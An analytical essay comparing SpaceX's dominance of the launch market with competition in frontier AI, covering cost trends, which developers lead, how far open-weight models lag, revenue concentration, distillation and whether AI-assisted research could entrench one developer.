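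SpaceX's cost target for Starship is extremely ambitious. A 99% reduction from the historical average in its filing, $18,500 per kilogram, would bring the cost down to $185. At that rate, a flight carrying 100 tonnes could cost no more than $18.5 million. A Falcon 9 flight probably costs SpaceX about $16.5 million, by the rough estimate based on Musk's figures. Starship would have to fly for about the same money with almost four times as many engines and nearly six times the payload.

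An invented example shows how much reuse this requires. Suppose a booster and upper stage together cost $100 million to build, and propellant, refurbishment and overheads come to $8.5 million per flight. To keep the cost per flight within $18.5 million, SpaceX would have to fly each vehicle ten times. With the 52 tonnes carried so far, that flight would cost $356 per kilogram, which misses the target but is well under half of the Falcon 9's estimated $940. If SpaceX discarded both stages every time, the same payload would cost about $2,090 per kilogram, more than twice the Falcon 9's figure.

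SpaceX also has to recover what it spends on developing Starship, which was $3.0 billion in 2025 and another $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. Cutting launch costs from $940 to $185 per kilogram would save about $1.7 billion a year on the 2,225 tonnes that SpaceX launched in 2025. At that rate, recovering the 2025 development spending alone would take almost two years. Starship therefore makes financial sense only if it carries far more than SpaceX launches today, which is why the company's plans for larger Starlink satellites and orbital data centres matter so much to it.

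The outlook for SpaceX's rivals depends on whether Starship can fly often and cheaply. If it can, the New Glenn, the Neutron and the Long March 10B would be a generation behind just as they come into regular service. All three discard their upper stages, and no rival has yet recovered one from orbit. If Starship remains expensive, rivals will still be competing mainly with the Falcon 9. Its cost has little further to fall, so rivals with reusable boosters could catch up with it.

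### Price or a patron

Very few of these providers would survive if every customer chose the cheapest suitable rocket. The table lists the main reason each one survives.

| Provider | Main support | Could it live on price alone? |
|---|---|---|
| CASC | Chinese state payloads, closed to foreigners | untested |
| Roscosmos (Russia) | Russian state payloads | no |
| Arianespace | European subsidies and reserved launches; Amazon | no |
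| ULA | US military contracts; Amazon | probably not |
| Blue Origin | Jeff Bezos's money; Amazon; US government contracts | possibly, if New Glenn flies often |
| LandSpace | investors, including a state-backed fund | possibly, within China |
| Rocket Lab | small-satellite customers; investors for the Neutron | yes, for small payloads |

CASC is listed as "untested" because its costs are secret and it faces hardly any open competition. Its rockets undercut Western prices in the 1990s and might do so again.

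ULA is a borderline case. It agreed to fly some military missions on Vulcan for about the same price per kilogram of capacity as SpaceX, which suggests it can compete on price. But its more recent orders cost the Space Force much more per mission than SpaceX's, and the civilian half of its business comes almost entirely from one customer with a reason to avoid SpaceX.

Bezos has paid for most of New Glenn himself, so Blue Origin hasn't had to live on launch revenue so far, and it doesn't depend on a state the way Arianespace does. Press reports have put the price of a New Glenn launch at about $110 million, which would be around $2,400 per kilogram for a full load, compared with about $4,200 on a Falcon 9. If that price covers Blue Origin's costs, New Glenn is the one large rocket that could take customers from SpaceX on price. Three flights in two years are too few to tell whether it does,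 and at that rate fixed costs alone would make each flight very expensive.

A launch provider with government backing is hard to drive out of the market. European governments kept paying for the Ariane 6 through four years of delays, and China would keep CASC whatever SpaceX charged. This is why the number of countries with their own launch providers has kept growing even as SpaceX's share of the mass launched has risen. Governments can also be slow to demand improvement. Europe chose an expendable design for the Ariane 6 in 2014, and the rocket was still expendable twelve years later. LandSpace, helped by private money and the prospect of a large market, went from a crash to a landing in eight and a half months.

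State support barely reduces SpaceX's share, however, because the supported providers launch so little. In 2025 everyone except SpaceX launched about 490 tonnes. To match SpaceX's 2,225 tonnes, they would need to add more than 1,700 tonnes a year, equal to about 109 full flights of the Long March 10B or 39 of New Glenn. China's two networks and Amazon's could create that much demand by the early 2030s if the new rockets fly as often as their builders hope. SpaceX's own total will also have changed by then, and 34 Starship flights a year at September's payload would offset that entire increase.

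## Frontier AI: which costs are falling, which are rising, and how many developers lead

A kilogram delivered to low Earth orbit is the same product today as in 1960, so one figure can describe how much cheaper launch has become. The best AI model is a new product every few months, and the "cost" of AI can mean three different things. The price of use, which is what a customer pays for work of a fixed quality, is falling very fast. So is the catch-up cost, which is what a developer spends to train a new model to an ability that already exists. The frontier cost, which is what it takes to train the best model of the day, is rising.

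### The price of use

AI companies mostly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens, about 300 times less, according to Epoch AI, an AI research institute. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

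Token prices exaggerate the fall, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price, which gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

log P = β₀ + β₁ × logit(S) + β₂ × t + ε

P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the model's score as a fraction, t is time in years and ε is the part the equation doesn't explain. Logit(S) is the logarithm of S/(1 − S), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The important number is β₂, which measures how the price changes each year at a fixed score. If β₂ is −2, each year's price is e⁻², or about 0.14, times the previous year's, roughly a sevenfold fall.

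Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. That estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the factor was a little over half as large. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

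To estimate how much of the fall was technical, they looked at open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After allowing for cheaper chips, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for that estimate.

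Prices of closed models, which only their developers control, fell slightly faster than those of open ones. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition was squeezing profit margins. If so, part of the price decline depends on having several developers. SpaceX's list price has barely fallen in real terms since it began reusing boosters, and an AI company without close rivals could also keep its savings instead of cutting prices.

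Customers who always want the newest model have gained much less. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices in the cheapest tier of models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running a whole benchmark on frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run.

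### The catch-up cost

Researchers usually measure the catch-up cost in compute, the number of calculations that training takes. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, and published estimates for the main phase of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

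One way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and reports that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because there are so few data points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar method and gets its 60× estimate by following whichever model matched each level with the least compute.

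Another approach fits a statistical model to all the data. A 2024 study of 231 language models estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Researchers using this approach often assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho, who has made this assumption, accepts that it is false and that correcting it could make the estimated decline up to nine times slower.

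Ho thinks much of the savings comes from better training data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's ability and needed only 3% of its training compute. Distillation is far more useful to a follower than to the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from.

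Other savings are available only to developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, a developer with a small budget gets less out of each new technique than the leaders do. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they wanted to explain.

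The performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Combined with Ho's central estimate, this implies that the dollar cost of catching up falls about 15-fold a year. That figure covers only the final training run and, like Terzi and Nicoli's launch cost data, leaves out research and development.

### The frontier cost

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. In an earlier study, from 2024, it estimated that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. In that study, hardware accounted for 47–67% of the full cost of developing models such as GPT-4, research staff for 29–49% and energy for only 2–6%.

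The cost of a single training run may have grown more slowly in recent years. Poleg, who tracks the costliest run in Epoch AI's database, reports a roughly tenfold increase between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or a doubling each year. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised the cost about 65-fold. Missing data probably explains some of the difference, since developers rarely disclose what their largest models cost. But Ho notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, so cost growth may really have slowed.

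A single training run is only a small part of what a leading developer pays for. tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $63 million, so a tenfold increase would bring the costliest run to around $600 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic now spends about as much on compute in three months as Blue Origin spent in ten years to reach orbit once, although the money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, who bring in revenue.

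Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Cloud computing companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Clawdbytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI article. Chips improve by 49% a year, so this spending buys about 2.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, which matches Epoch AI's count of chip sales. If training compute grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles each year. Developers can keep that up only until they have most of the world's AI chips.

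### One model, three costs

In an invented example, a developer trains the best model of the day for $100 million, and customers pay $1 per task. The table assumes that each year the price of use falls sevenfold, the catch-up cost falls 15-fold, and the frontier cost rises 3.5-fold.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a task at the year-0 standard | $1.00 | $0.14 | $0.02 |
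| Cost of training a model to the year-0 standard | $100 million | $6.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost of training the best model of the year | $100 million | $350 million | $1,225 million |

These trends are compatible because the leading developer puts its savings into more training, so better software makes the frontier advance faster without making it cheaper to reach. Each year a dollar buys 15 times as much effective training, and the developer also spends 3.5 times as many dollars, so its new model gets about 50 times as much effective training as the last one.

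The catch-up figures are very uncertain. Matching the old model in year 2 would cost $11 million at the low end of Ho's interval and $18,000 at the high end. The best model of year 2 would cost more than 100 times even the larger figure. A company content to be two years behind can therefore enter for a small fraction of what it costs to lead.

### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model on 3 December 2026, with 368 points on a long-run index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Astra was better at mathematics and Fable at software engineering.

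A two-point lead on Epoch AI's index is very small. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds models and tests, which can move older scores by a few points, as Globaia explains.

Google has led or been close behind. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 on the firm's main index, and both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.

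The leading developer on Artificial Analysis's indices has changed at least five times in two years. OpenAI led at the end of 2024 and lost first place to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. It regained the lead with GPT-5 in August, lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November and was ahead again by April 2026. Anthropic had overtaken it by June, when Claude Fable 5 became the first public model to reach 323 points on the long-run index. Four companies have held the lead since the middle of 2025, whereas SpaceX alone has carried more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023.

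Customers have also switched quickly. Software developers can send requests to many companies' models through a service called OpenRouter. In early 2025, according to tmychow, the median model stayed among OpenRouter's five most used for only three weeks. People who use a chatbot directly probably switch less readily, since changing takes them more effort than it takes a developer to edit a line of code.

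The list of leaders is slightly longer when ranked by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) names five developers at the compute frontier in late 2025. OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the estimates overlap. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, xAI was probably fifth, and Meta's position was unclear. Anthropic's later rise to first place shows that the developer with the most compute doesn't always have the best model.

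A reasonable count for December 2026 is three leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI and Meta have enough computing power to challenge them, and xAI has led before. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models in its review of 2025. Lists based on public models may miss changes in the lead, because developers often have stronger unreleased models.

### How far behind the followers are

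The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a public closed model first matched its score to when the developer published its weights. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because it lengthens by a day every day until a better open model appears.

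The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier releases lagged by two to six months, with no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete. The gap on Epoch AI's index averaged eight points, which would be almost seven months of progress at the index's usual pace, so the frontier must have moved unusually fast just before the comparison.

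The lag is longer on some specialised or private tests. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking ability in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even by accident, so the private results may be closer to the difference that users notice.

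Even a lag of eight months is short given how little some followers spend. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, estimates that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in mid-2026.

The general fall in the cost of catching up explains only part of this. That cost falls 15-fold a year, so waiting 3.4 months roughly halves the cost of training. Zhipu must have saved the rest in other ways, for example by distilling stronger models, running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. Its low spending is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to take the lead.

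### Shares of revenue and usage

Revenue is more concentrated than ability. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $65 billion in July 2026, and OpenAI's was $40 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?* (2026). Their combined $105 billion matches the total in Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% that of the two American companies.

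The formula used for launch converts these figures into an effective number of developers. Google doesn't report revenue from its models separately, so the last two rows of the table use invented amounts for it. The calculation divides the Chinese revenue equally among the six companies, but an unequal split would barely change the result.

| Developers included | Anthropic's share | Effective number |
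|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 62% | 1.9 |
| The same, plus six Chinese companies | 56% | 2.3 |
| The same, plus Google at $20 billion | 48% | 2.9 |
| The same, plus Google at $40 billion | 42% | 3.2 |

The effective number of developers is therefore probably between two and a little over three. Launch had 1.46 effective providers by mass in 2025, but that figure includes SpaceX's own satellites. AI revenue comes only from outside customers, so the closer comparison is the launch figure without SpaceX's own payloads, which is about 3.6. On that basis, AI sales are at least as concentrated as launch sales, though the comparison is rough because the AI figure is based on revenue and the launch figure on mass.

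Usage on OpenRouter looks very different. Chinese models' share rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Evli. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts DeepSeek's share at about 17.6% and Anthropic's at 15.4%. If no developer had a larger share than DeepSeek, the effective number of developers (1/H) was at least about 5.7, because the index H cannot exceed the largest share.

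OpenRouter covers only a small and price-conscious part of the market. As Wing VC notes, people using ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products directly generate far more traffic, and Anthropic and OpenAI still earn most of the industry's revenue because they charge more. Revenue is biased the other way, understating how widely people use open-weight models, because anyone can run these models on their own computers without paying the developer.

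Neither measure shows how secure a leader's position is. In early 2026, Epoch AI observed that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if those trends continued, but Epoch called that extrapolation aggressive and said only that a crossover was likely in 2026 or 2027. By August 2026, Anthropic was well ahead. The effective number doesn't change when two companies swap places, although the swap matters more to a forecaster than the number does.

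The effective number is also calculated as if developers were separate rivals, although they may depend on one another. The best example is SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI had bought the social network X in 2025. SpaceX reports that its AI segment, which includes both businesses, lost $6.355 billion in 2025, more than the $4.423 billion operating profit of the segment that includes Starlink.

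xAI had built some of the world's largest data centres to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent part of that capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. According to Clawdbytes, Anthropic gets the whole of a data centre called Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. By November, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 alone had the power of 1.5 million H100s, more than any other known AI data centre.

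At the full rate, the contract brings SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter. That would be about half of the $7.6 billion its AI business earned in the third quarter of 2026, and more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute. SpaceX therefore earns a large part of its AI revenue from the success of a rival, Anthropic, which depends on SpaceX for much of the computing power it uses to stay ahead.

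## Whether the causes of SpaceX's dominance are present in frontier AI

Three companies share the lead in frontier AI, but commercial launch also had several strong competitors when the Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. The case for expecting a single AI leader is that the causes of SpaceX's rise are now at work in AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. SpaceX gained a cost advantage that its rivals lacked.
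2. It used that advantage to launch far more, partly by creating its own demand.
3. Launching more widened the gap.
4. Rivals could not copy the advantage for years.
5. Frontier AI has the same features.
6. One developer will therefore probably come to dominate frontier AI.

### How well the argument fits launch

Most of this is true of launch. The Falcon 9 was far cheaper than its rivals even before SpaceX reused a booster, Starlink later supplied about three quarters of its flights, and rivals took about ten years to land a booster. The claim that volume widened the gap is the weakest step. Practice lowers a rocket family's costs by only about 8% each time cumulative volume doubles, so volume helped SpaceX mainly by spreading its overheads over more flights and funding new rockets.

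The argument also leaves out the rivals' troubles. The invasion of Ukraine ended Western use of Russian rockets, and Ariane 6, Vulcan and New Glenn all fell behind schedule. SpaceX would probably have led the market anyway, but by less.

| Provider | Cost advantage | Secure demand | What held rivals back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, 1981–86 | none; it cost more | US government payloads | subsidised prices | lost its main role after an accident |
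| Ariane, 1980s–90s | governments had paid for development | some European payloads | American launch problems | over half the commercial market |
| ULA, 2006–15 | none known | US military payloads | the military's demand for a long record | a monopoly on large military launches |
| CASC, 2025 | unknown | Chinese state payloads | a closed market | 93% of its home market |
| SpaceX, 2025 | large | Starlink; US government payloads | about ten years' lead in reuse | 82% of the world's mass to orbit |

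ULA and CASC show that a provider can hold nearly all of a home market without any known cost advantage if its government buys from nobody else. The Shuttle shows that government backing may not be enough. Of these providers, only SpaceX came to dominate worldwide, and only SpaceX had both a large cost advantage and demand it created itself. A single case isn't enough to tell whether SpaceX needed both.

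### Private and shared cost cuts

Falling costs don't concentrate a market by themselves. If better chips halve every developer's costs, a developer that was 10% cheaper than its rival is still 10% cheaper. Customers pay less and buy more, but they have no new reason to switch. If only one developer's costs halve, it can undercut the others, or keep its prices and spend the extra profit on better models. A cost cut that one firm keeps therefore concentrates a market, while one that all firms share generally does not. (A shared cut in running costs alone can still favour the largest firm, because fixed costs then make up more of the total.)

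Experience can be private or shared too, depending on how much of it leaks to rivals. The leader's cost advantage is:

A = 1 − (1 − r)^d, with d = log₂(E₁/E₂)

Here r is the fall in cost with each doubling of experience, and d is the number of doublings between the leader's experience, E₁, and the rival's, E₂. If a share s of each firm's know-how spills over to the other, then:

E₁ = x₁ + s × x₂ and E₂ = x₂ + s × x₁

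where x₁ and x₂ are what each firm has produced itself. The table gives the leader eight times its rival's output and uses the two learning rates that Terzi and Nicoli estimated for launch.

| Know-how that spills over | Experience: leader / rival | Advantage at 8% per doubling | Advantage at 21.2% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 / 1 | 22% | 51% |
| a quarter | 8.25 / 3 | 11% | 29% |
| half | 8.5 / 5 | 6% | 17% |
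| all | 9 / 9 | 0% | 0% |

Without spillovers, the leader is three doublings ahead. If half of all know-how spills over, the lead shrinks to about three quarters of a doubling, because the rival gains far more from the leader than the leader gains from the rival. The 8% column is the better guide to a single firm, since the 21.2% rate covers the whole industry and includes the effect of new designs.

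### What AI developers share

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of AI's progress is private. They compared the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. They fitted this equation:

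logit(S) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

S is the score and C is the training compute. δ is the effect of gains that all developers made over time, ν is the effect particular to one developer, and ε is the effect particular to one model. The formula 10^(effect/β) converts an effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. β is 0.789 and the shared effect for the latest period is 0.692, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 10^0.877, or 7.5, times as much compute to match a typical model of late 2024.

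Private differences in efficiency were much smaller among the leading developers than among developers of smaller models, some of which were up to 61 times as efficient as others. By estimates converted in the same way, Google was about 6 times as efficient as a typical small developer, Anthropic 9 times, OpenAI 10 times and xAI 13 times. The highest of these figures is only about twice the lowest, and most are too imprecise to rank the four companies.

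Compute mattered far more at the frontier. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. On this evidence, rivals with enough money can buy the main advantage in AI, whereas nobody could buy a reusable Falcon 9 booster.

The study has important gaps, though. It leaves out reasoning models, which now lead the field, because the data didn't include the compute they use while answering. Adding ten of them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute. The compute figures for some large closed models are also estimates made by outsiders.

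Better chips are one of the clearest gains that AI companies share. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the AI market, cites an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. When one supplier sells to nearly everyone, a better chip lowers costs for all its customers. Google designs its own chips, which could give it a private advantage, but it also sells computing power to Anthropic.

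AI developers also used to learn from each other's published methods. Google described the Transformer design in a public paper in 2017. Korinek and Vipra report that most developers shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that competition has since ended the practice.

Employees who leave AI companies still take secrets with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. tmychow contrasts AI with proprietary trading, where noncompete agreements often bar departing employees from working for competitors for as long as three years. California, home to much of the AI industry, doesn't allow such agreements. But hiring is an expensive way to learn secrets, because newcomers must outbid the leaders for the same few people.

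AI developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Launch has no real equivalent, since watching a Falcon 9 land mainly shows a rival that landing is possible. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees this as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

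Some prominent American developers borrow too, and now build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

Developers try to limit this kind of copying. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen answers for users who appeared to be training rival systems, then reversed it after researchers objected. A developer could also keep its best model to itself, but it would give up sales.

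User data seems to be a weaker private advantage in frontier AI than it was for search engines and social networks. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that progress now depends mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need well-designed problems and ways to check answers more than they need records of customers' chats. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's by working with people.

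Know-how seems to spread much faster in AI than in launch. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, while rivals took about ten years to land a booster after SpaceX did. But followers have mostly shown that they can match a recent model, which takes less compute than building the next leading one.

### From sales to a bigger lead

An AI developer with more customers can turn that volume into a lead, because the extra revenue buys compute that improves its next model. Unlike know-how, revenue doesn't spill over to rivals.

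However, the returns to compute diminish. Mertens and colleagues fitted an equation in which ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. If the leader scores 90% on a test, a rival with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would score about 80%. That gap could still be worth a lot commercially, since revenue is more concentrated than ability.

Rivals can also raise money from investors without having customers first. tmychow lists six AI developers backed by Andreessen Horowitz and seven by Sequoia Capital, and both lists include OpenAI and xAI. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI made its new investors agree in October 2024 not to fund its rivals, which suggests it saw rivals' access to capital as a threat.

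Investors may not keep funding frontier developers at this scale. tmychow estimates that a frontier training run in 2028 will cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion. Even $152 billion would take all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. If outside funding stopped, the developers with the most revenue would have a much larger advantage than they do now.

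### AI research as captive demand

Starlink gave SpaceX a customer that no rival could win. The nearest counterpart in AI is a developer using its own models to speed up its research. Rivals cannot compete for this work if it relies on secret code and unreleased models. The work also contributes directly to the developer's next product.

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on its next model. Its lead can keep growing as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. If a model could improve itself without human help, a small lead might become a monopoly.

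But every leading developer can use AI in its research, while SpaceX was for years the only launch company with anything like Starlink. A developer gains on its rivals only if its internal models help more than theirs do.

In a hypothetical example, a leader is three months ahead of a follower. AI speeds up the leader's research by 50% and the follower's by 40%, because the follower's models are older. In a year the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months without AI, and the follower makes 16.8 months' worth, so the gap grows from 3 months' worth of progress to 4.2. The follower, now working faster, would still need only three months to cover that gap. If AI sped up both by 50%, the gap would stay at 3 months' worth, and the follower could cover it in two months.

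Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about how much AI speeds up its research. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

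On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also named Google's own chips, data centres and products as competitive advantages, and said that human oversight would continue (羅, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, 2026).

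Both statements could be true, since research may be getting so much harder that AI has to contribute a great deal just to keep progress steady. The statements are also partly about different things, because Kavukcuoglu was explaining faster releases as well as better models. The October statement is stronger evidence because it gives measurements, while the November one is an executive's general remark.

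Neither statement shows Google pulling away from Anthropic and OpenAI, as the comparison with Starlink would require. The comparison would fit better if one developer kept a much stronger model for internal use. Rivals could not then distill the model from answers passed on by customers, and the developer could keep using it to widen its lead without outsiders seeing.

### States and buyers that want alternatives

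Governments kept many launch providers in business that could not have survived by competing on price, and they may do the same in AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, calculates concentration from how many frontier models each organisation releases. Its figures imply about 20 effective providers in 2025 if each developer is counted separately. If developers are grouped by country, the figures imply a fall from 3.4 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2026, as model development consolidated in the United States and China.

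The count of releases includes minor models as well as leading ones, so twenty is far too high for the number of leaders. The country figure is more useful. China is unlikely to let an American company become its only source of advanced AI, just as it doesn't let SpaceX launch its satellites. American limits on chip sales give it another reason to support its own developers.

This makes a worldwide monopoly less likely, but it doesn't protect a second American developer. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that the rivalry with China that makes Washington reluctant to restrain SpaceX could have a similar effect in AI. In launch, the US and China each have one provider that carries more than 90% of the mass the country launches.

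Governments are also customers, and a customer with one supplier has little bargaining power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the US government deliberately excluded Anthropic while reaching an agreement with OpenAI, to keep several suppliers in competition. The government may have planned less than the paper claims. The US Space Force pays extra to have three launch providers, but in 2006 the government allowed its two main launch providers to merge.

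Private buyers can keep several AI developers in business more easily than satellite operators can support several rocket companies. Amazon booked launches on three new rockets, but all three ran late, so it had to turn to SpaceX. By contrast, the programming tool Cursor combines models from several developers, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes. Many companies also use software that sends each request to whichever model suits it, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) says this may lower switching costs over time.

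Some customers will still find it hard to switch providers. A company that has built a product around one model's features, or spent months learning how to adapt it, loses some of that work when it switches. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that AI's expected economic gains depend partly on customers being able to change suppliers cheaply. Consumers may be the least likely to switch. tmychow compares chatbots to search engines, where people tend to choose one and stay with it.

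### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra argue mainly that a frontier model is expensive to train but relatively cheap to run. One model can also serve many industries, so its developer can spread the training cost across them. They compare AI with early digital platforms, where years of fierce competition and heavy losses ended with one or a few survivors.

At most G/F developers can break even, where G is what all customers pay in a year beyond the cost of running the models, and F is what each developer must spend that year on research and training to stay at the frontier. With invented figures of $60 billion for G and $20 billion for F, the market can support three developers. If F triples while G only doubles, it can support two.

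Korinek and Vipra said in 2024 that it was unclear whether investment needs or expected profits would rise faster. Since then, revenue has grown faster than spending on compute at the two largest sellers, Anthropic and OpenAI. By early 2026, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and its compute spending fourfold, while OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4-fold and its compute spending threefold. The difference at OpenAI is small, and at weaker developers, spending may already be growing faster than revenue.

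Some of Korinek and Vipra's own evidence points towards continued competition. In a September 2023 draft, they described OpenAI as well ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. Observers thought prices barely covered running costs. This is close to Bertrand competition, where sellers of similar products undercut one another until no profit is left. However, prices that low can't cover the cost of training, so a price war could start the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra fear.

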